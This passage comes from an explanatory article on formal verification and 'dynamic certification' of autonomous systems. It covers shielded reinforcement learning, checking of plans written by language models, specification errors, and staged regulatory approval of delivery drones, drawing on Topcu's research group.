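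These theorems tolerate errors in the transition probabilities but assume that the model describes the observations correctly. Suppose the model treats a missed car as impossible, but the robot's detector misses one. The program then removes the true state from the list, and the shield may let the robot cross. If the model instead allows for a miss at any time, "car near" may stay on the list indefinitely, and the robot may never cross.

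Carr and colleagues tested five deep-learning methods in six grid worlds. The table gives the number of episodes with a violation for one of these methods, REINFORCE, averaged over the six worlds. Training lasted 5,000 episodes.

| Setting | Violations during learning | Violations after learning |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield switched off suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
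| Shield phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

Without a shield, about 63% of training episodes ended in a violation. Giving the unshielded learner a list of the states the robot might currently be in helped it learn but didn't make it safe, because the list doesn't show what could happen next. The guarantee ends as soon as the shield can be off, but phasing the shield out gradually worked surprisingly well, and Carr and colleagues suggest it for cases where a violation would be unfortunate but not dangerous.

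The shield's effect on performance varied. In a maze of traps, a robot choosing actions at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield and reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. When the robot had to evade a faster pursuer, the shield made little difference to the trained learner's performance. The zeros in the table confirm the theorem only for simulated sensors that behaved exactly as modeled.

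### Plans written by language models

Topcu's recent work includes systems in which a language or vision model decides what a robot should do. *Neurosymbolic planning using natural language communication for cooperative autonomous vehicles* (Bhatt, Li and colleagues, including Topcu, 2026) describes UNCAP, which lets cars exchange plain-language descriptions of their surroundings. Each message includes a confidence value statistically calibrated against actual reliability, and the receiving car gives more weight to messages that reduce its uncertainty. An off-the-shelf vision-language model then decides whether to merge, wait or yield. Neel Bhatt, a research scientist at the Center for Autonomy, reports on his website that UNCAP used 63% less bandwidth and raised driving-safety scores by 31%. These are measured results, and the method does not prove that a decision to merge is safe.

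*RepV*, by Yang, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), again including Topcu, relies more on proof. A language model writes a robot's plan as a short program, for instance to cross an intersection. Another program turns the plan into an automaton, and a model checker determines whether the automaton satisfies a temporal-logic formula in a finite model of the world. This takes less than a tenth of a second and amounts to a proof, but someone has to write a formula for every rule.

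RepV is meant to make that unnecessary for new rules. It uses a second language model to judge whether the plan obeys a rule in plain English, then estimates whether that answer is correct. To make this estimate, the researchers trained a small neural network on 400 plans that the model checker had already checked. The network turns each plan, together with the language model's explanation, into a point in a ten-dimensional space where correct and incorrect answers form separate clusters. The paper calls a plan "safe" if the language model and the model checker agree about it, so a plan that runs into pedestrians is "safe" if the language model correctly classifies it as breaking the rule.

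RepV also gives each verdict a "probabilistic guarantee", which it estimates from another 400 plans. If *c* is the centre of the nearer cluster and *d* is the new point's distance from it, the guarantee is

Pr(a point belongs to *c*'s cluster | its distance from *c* is at most *d*).

In the paper's example, the language model wrongly labeled a plan as breaking the rule "Always avoiding pedestrians". RepV estimated a 97.1% chance that the plan complied, and the model checker confirmed that it did.

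The figure is an average over all points at least as close to the centre as the new one. The new point lies at the outer edge of that region, where errors are probably more common, so its own chance of being right may be lower. The estimate also assumes that new cases resemble the 400 calibration plans, which came from simulated driving under the 15 training rules. RepV is meant for new rules and new robots, which may not meet this assumption. The assumption held up fairly well in tests with 40 plans and five rules for each type of robot. Accuracy was at least 95% for a simulated car and a wheeled robot, and 90% for a legged robot and a drone, or about 20 wrong verdicts in 200 for each.

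The model checker's proof doesn't cover the robot's perception. The plans call a function named `pedestrian_observed()`, and the proof covers how the program uses the result, but not whether the function returns "true" when a pedestrian is actually there.

The same limit applies to work outside Topcu's group. In *SafeInferCom*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) check a language model's plan while the model is still reasoning, and stop the model as soon as a formal verifier accepts a plan. This prevents the model from overwriting a good plan with a bad one. An accepted plan has passed a formal check, which is stronger than RepV's estimate. But Xu and colleagues state that the guarantee is relative to the task specification they supply and excludes omissions from the model and failures of perception or physical execution.

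### When the specification is wrong

A specification can fail to express what its writer meant. RepV's paper gives the rule "Yield to pedestrian" as a formula without brackets. With ○ for "at the next step", the intended meaning is presumably

□(pedestrian → ○¬move),

so that whenever there is a pedestrian, the robot doesn't move at the next step. By the usual convention, however, the formula without brackets means

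(□pedestrian) → ○¬move.

This specification requires the robot to stop only if a pedestrian stays there forever. A plan that drives at a pedestrian who later walks away would satisfy it, and a model checker would correctly report that it does.

The Singapore rules about the one-metre gap and the double white line raise a harder problem, because each is clear and sensible. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues point out that a car can obey both only if the lane has room for two cars and the gap. For cars 1.8 metres wide, that means at least 4.6 metres. In a narrower lane, synthesis can reveal the conflict, but it can't determine which rule should be relaxed. Engineers could let the car cross the line when the other lane is empty, let it pass slowly with a smaller gap, or make it wait indefinitely behind the parked vehicle. Each choice gives a different specification, and a program could then prove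 that a controller satisfies it.

In *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems*, Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues (2022), including Topcu, acknowledge that formal methods "do not guide the translation of our desired values and acceptable risk" into formal models. In their example, a delivery drone must land on the spot if it loses its wireless connection. In a city, where buildings weaken the signal, this seemingly safe rule can bring the drone down on a delivery robot. The designer therefore limits the probability of landing on the robot, but someone still has to choose that limit and decide what else counts as a hazard. If the model lists only the robot as a hazard, a landing on a pedestrian doesn't count towards the limit.

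Bakirtzis and colleagues add that many apparent failures of autonomous systems involve a machine that works properly but whose definition of success differs from its users'. They write that these differences often appear only once untrained people start using the system.

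## How can assurance keep up with a system that changes?

Approval granted before a machine enters service can't account for wrong assumptions that people discover only afterward. Topcu proposes to keep revising the approval. He developed this approach, *dynamic certification*, with Georgios Bakirtzis, Steven Carr and David Danks.

### The 2020 workshops

Part of the idea comes from three workshops that Topcu chaired between October 2019 and July 2020 at the request of two US government working groups, with more than 100 participants from universities, industry, government and non-profit organisations. In the resulting report, *Assured Autonomy* (2020), Topcu, Bliss and colleagues wrote that assurance is "context-dependent and not once and for all". Formal verification starts from what engineers know about a system and its surroundings, and with a learning system that knowledge changes while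 the system runs. They therefore wanted engineers to "design, provisionally verify, continually re-validate the assumptions, and continually iterate the design".

Topcu and colleagues also described a chicken-or-egg dilemma. Nobody can deploy autonomous systems at scale without proper assurance, but complete assurance requires evidence available only from deployment at scale. They thought certification could help through "calculated risk-taking".

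This is one reason they warned against too much assurance as well as too little. Weak requirements put the public at risk today, while very strict ones keep people safe today but may stifle innovation and leave society exposed to future shocks. The report draws examples of lost opportunities from the pandemic. A delivery robot still waiting for approval in 2020 could not have brought medicine to anyone in quarantine. Onerous certification can also keep small companies out of the market. *Assured Autonomy*, Topcu's slides about the report, presents the two dangers side by side.

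The workshop report left open when an update to a system should require recertification. Any certification scheme for systems that learn has to include a rule for this.

### Approving a use in a context

Bakirtzis and colleagues define dynamic certification as "the iterative revision of permissible (use, context) pairs". "Deliver parcels in a suburb" is one such pair, and approval for it doesn't extend to delivering parcels in a city. A base model with four parts underlies the list of approved pairs, and designers can leave any part incomplete at first and revise it later.

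| Part of the base model | What it describes | Example for a delivery drone |
|---|---|---|
| Modules | The system's components and what each one does | Navigation software, wireless link |
| Contexts | Where the system should be able to work | Suburb, city |
| Mappings | Which behaviour counts as success in each context | Deliver the parcel; land on the spot if the connection fails |
| Variations | Changes in the surroundings that the system must withstand | A ground robot that moves at random |

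Certifiers usually take a system's design as fixed and decide only where people may use the system. Bakirtzis and colleagues would let the design change during certification, so if a drone does badly in a city, the remedy may be a better radio. They want certification to start before anyone builds the drone, when changes are cheapest.

### Testing in stages

*Early-phase testing* takes place in a laboratory or another tightly controlled setting. Engineers check that the modules together produce the intended behaviour, and they build the models for later analysis. For the drone, they could simulate its decisions on a grid and look for places where it gets stuck.

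In *transitional testing*, engineers try the system in real surroundings under close control, such as a large industrial park with little public traffic. They want to find out where it fails and how much its environment can vary. Bakirtzis and colleagues stress that this is exploration, so engineers should deliberately put the system into hard situations. If a drone passes every test at this stage, the tests may have been too easy.

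*Confirmatory testing* is supervised use of the system, restricted only by the approved pairs. It measures how reliable the system is and checks whether the system's definition of success matches its users'.

The stages don't have to run in order. If a trial in the industrial park shows that the model was wrong about the wireless connection, the engineers return to the early phase, correct the model and recalculate. Regulators can also reduce a system's permissions. *Navigating the sociotechnical labyrinth* (Bakirtzis, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2024), a chapter with Topcu as last author, gives the example of a drone that starts with permission to fly over rural areas in daylight. It may later gain permission for night flights or denser areas, but regulators can restrict or revoke a permission if the drone's performance declines or a new risk appears.

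The two texts differ somewhat on monitoring. In 2022, the researchers wrote that supervisors could gradually reduce it as they learned the system's exact behaviour, while the 2024 chapter calls for continuous monitoring. Reducing monitoring makes sense for a system that has stopped changing, but if a drone is still learning, supervisors who watch it less may not notice when their knowledge goes out of date.

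### The drone and the delivery robot

Bakirtzis and colleagues illustrate the method with the drone that must land on the spot when it loses its connection, while a delivery robot moves below. They represent the streets as a grid and assume the robot moves at random, because the drone's designer doesn't control it. At each step, the drone loses its connection with probability *p*₁. Once it has landed, it regains the connection with probability *p*₂ per step and can take off again.

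At the start of testing, nobody knows *p*₁ or *p*₂. The researchers therefore use a *parametric MDP*, an MDP in which some probabilities are unknowns. A program can then calculate the chance of success for many possible values before anyone has measured the real ones. With U for "until", the requirement is

¬Crash U Goal,

which means that the drone must reach its goal and must not share a location with the robot while on the ground before then. (A crash on the flight home would not violate this formula.) For each pair of values, a model checker called Storm computes the policy with the highest probability of satisfying the requirement.

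The researchers first consider a designer who assumes *p*₁ = *p*₂ because both depend on signal strength. Under this assumption, the drone completes its mission without an incident at least about 93% of the time, whatever value they share. This would be a poor record for a real service. If deliveries are independent, a drone with a 93% success rate has a 52% chance of failing at least once in ten deliveries.

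The assumption is also doubtful, since a weak signal should make the drone lose its connection more often and regain it more slowly. A simplified calculation, not taken from the paper, shows how much this can matter. Suppose that in each step on the ground, the robot first has a probability *r* of hitting the drone, and if it misses, the connection returns with probability *p*₂. The risk of an incident for each step of flight is then

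*p*₁ × *r* / (*r* + *p*₂ − *rp*₂).

If *p*₁ = *p*₂, the risk cannot exceed *r*, because a drone that lands often also takes off again quickly. With *r* = 2% and both probabilities at 0.5, the risk is just under 2%. If *p*₂ is 0.1 instead, the drone spends much longer on the ground and the risk rises to about 8.5%.

In Bakirtzis and colleagues' example, the designer discovers during later testing that the two probabilities differ. The designer then goes back to the early phase and computes the chance of success for each combination of *p*₁ and *p*₂. The result can lead to a condition for deployment, such as *p*₁ between 0 and 0.15. The researchers expect this range in the suburb and higher values in the city, so the same drone might get permission for the suburb but not for the city.

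The designer could then fit a more reliable radio, or the city could add signal towers. Another option is to let the drone land on rooftops, where the robot can't go, and wait on each one until it can cross safely to the next. The researchers report that such a policy succeeds whatever *p*₁ and *p*₂ are. Safety no longer depends on the radio, though it does depend on the roofs being free. The drone may also wait a very long time for the robot to leave the area around the goal, so the researchers suggest adding battery charge to the model.

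In the example, the model helps with testing because accidents are too rare to measure quickly, while lost connections are common enough to measure. If the drone keeps its connection for 19 steps in a row, testers can be 95% confident that *p*₁ is below 0.15, because 0.85¹⁹ is about 4.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, which is unlikely if all of them are on the same street. The measurement also doesn't cover hazards that the model leaves out.

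### The comparison with drug approval

Bakirtzis and colleagues compare dynamic certification, their proposal, to how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves medicines. The agency first allows a drug for limited uses under careful oversight, then broadens the approval as further studies and monitoring show that the drug is safe and effective. They call this process an "existence proof" that dynamic certification can work, but acknowledge that regulators can't apply the FDA's procedures directly to autonomous systems.

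Much of the comparison holds. A narrow first approval limits how many people a mistake can harm, and evidence from one group of patients can justify a careful trial in a similar group. Machines may be easier to withdraw than drugs, since an operator can bar a whole fleet from a district by changing its software, while a recalled drug may remain in people's homes.

The comparison is weakest when the product changes. A drug has the same active ingredient in the last trial as in the first, so all the evidence is about the same product. A robot's next software version may behave differently, and a faulty update can reach the whole fleet at once. Regulators may never collect enough evidence about any version if they treat each one as a new product, but if they treat all versions as the same product, they may use old evidence to justify permissions that the new software hasn't been shown to deserve.

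A formal model allows an approach between these extremes, because engineers can use it to see what each piece of evidence supports. Suppose an update changes only the drone's radio. Engineers have to measure *p*₁ and *p*₂ again, but if the values stay within the approved range, the rest of the calculation still applies. If the update replaces the program that chooses the route, engineers have to verify the new policy, because the model checker evaluated the old one. They can still use what they know about the streets and the signal. This partly answers the workshop report's question about recertification, at least for changes that the model can represent. The approach is harder to apply to a large neural network, because retraining it for one purpose can alter its behaviour elsewhere.

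Unlike participants in a drug trial, pedestrians under a drone's flight path usually haven't agreed to take part. This is a reason to do as much of the risky testing as possible in closed areas.

### What a certificate can promise

Bakirtzis and colleagues write that it is "impossible to make autonomous systems 100% safe 100% of the time". They add that regulators can't demand infallible guarantees, since a guarantee may rest on incorrect assumptions. The 2024 chapter recommends dynamic certification especially where guarantees of safety or performance are unavailable.

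What remains is a bounded risk in stated conditions. For the drone, a certificate could take the form

if *p*₁ ≤ 0.15 and *p*₂ ≥ *b*, then Pr(¬Crash U Goal) ≥ *q*,

for a particular design on a particular kind of street, with *b* and *q* taken from the model checker's results. Such a certificate would answer Topcu's question about knowledge, conditions and confidence, which he called "central" in the Oden Institute's feature. People would know that a mission succeeds with probability at least *q*. The conditions would be the limits on *p*₁ and *p*₂ and the assumption about how the robot moves, and the confidence would come from the measurements.

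Such a claim is weaker than a shield's guarantee that no violation will ever occur within its model, but engineers can keep checking the claim's conditions during operation. If the drone starts losing its connection in a quarter of its steps, the operator can ground it before an accident. However, monitoring works only for quantities that somebody thought to include. If the robot's owner starts sending it to the drone's usual landing spots, *p*₁ and *p*₂ will look normal while the risk rises.

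### The research under way in 2026

Topcu now leads a project on dynamic certification with researchers from six universities. The project is part of the Multidisciplinary University Research Initiative (MURI), a US defence programme, and the Center for Autonomy says the Office of Naval Research supports it. According to the Center's *KXAN Austin News Feature* (2026), the project builds on Topcu's research from 2023. He and his co-authors revised the drone paper that same year.

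Levy describes three directions. The first is to find out what designers, operators and users each expect of a safe system, and how these expectations change. The second is to develop verification methods that work with learning components, so a system can adapt while keeping "quantifiable safety margins". The third is to understand how guarantees weaken outside the conditions engineers have tested.

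The third direction addresses a gap in the staged approach. The 2024 chapter recommends gathering evidence about "nearby" uses and contexts before extending a permission, but it can be hard to tell what is near. On the drone's grid, a city with *p*₁ = 0.16 looks very close to a suburb with *p*₁ = 0.15, but the real city may also have cranes and crowds, which the grid doesn't represent. The problem is especially serious in the project's test domains, such as shipboard firefighting, because the environment can change during a single mission.

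These are aims, and Levy reports no results from the project. The published drone example is a calculation on a grid, with policies computed in advance. It does not demonstrate the claim in the Center for Autonomy's *Axios News Feature* (2026), a promotional summary, that dynamic certification verifies "in milliseconds" that a vehicle's software is making safe decisions.

The same summary proposes that the city, state regulators and developers share safety data. This would help because most of the evidence about robotaxis comes from the companies that want permission to expand. Shweta Shrivastava, a senior director at Waymo, told Axios that the company has its own systems for monitoring undesired behaviour. Such monitoring can improve the cars, but regulators can't base decisions on it unless they see the records. From 28 May 2026, Texas law required companies to meet certain standards and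 hold a state permit. University of Texas researchers and first responders want the state to require ongoing checks as well. Cities can't impose such checks because state law overrides local regulation of autonomous vehicles.

Topcu also spoke with the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in September 2026 about how to manage the risks of autonomy in space as missions become faster, more complex and more numerous, according to the Center for Autonomy. Staged approval would be difficult for spacecraft, since a probe bound for a distant planet may have no chance of a limited trial there first.

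Topcu also leads HAMLET ("Humans and Autonomous Machines Learning to Effectively Team"), a project supported by a separate five-year MURI award, this one sponsored by the Air Force Office of Scientific Research. It aims to develop rigorous ways to test and verify autonomous systems that make ethical decisions. Agreeing on a specification for these systems may be harder than checking it, because people who agree that a drone shouldn't land on a robot may still disagree about whom a rescue robot should help first.

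Topcu told The Daily Texan that he wants continuous evaluation to account for changes in "our expectations of what 'safe' means". This makes the task harder, because a system could then lose a permission even if neither it nor its surroundings had changed. Fridovich-Keil considers it an open question what dynamic certification can achieve at all. He told the newspaper that the ideal result of the project would be to discover the limits of safety systems that adapt over time.
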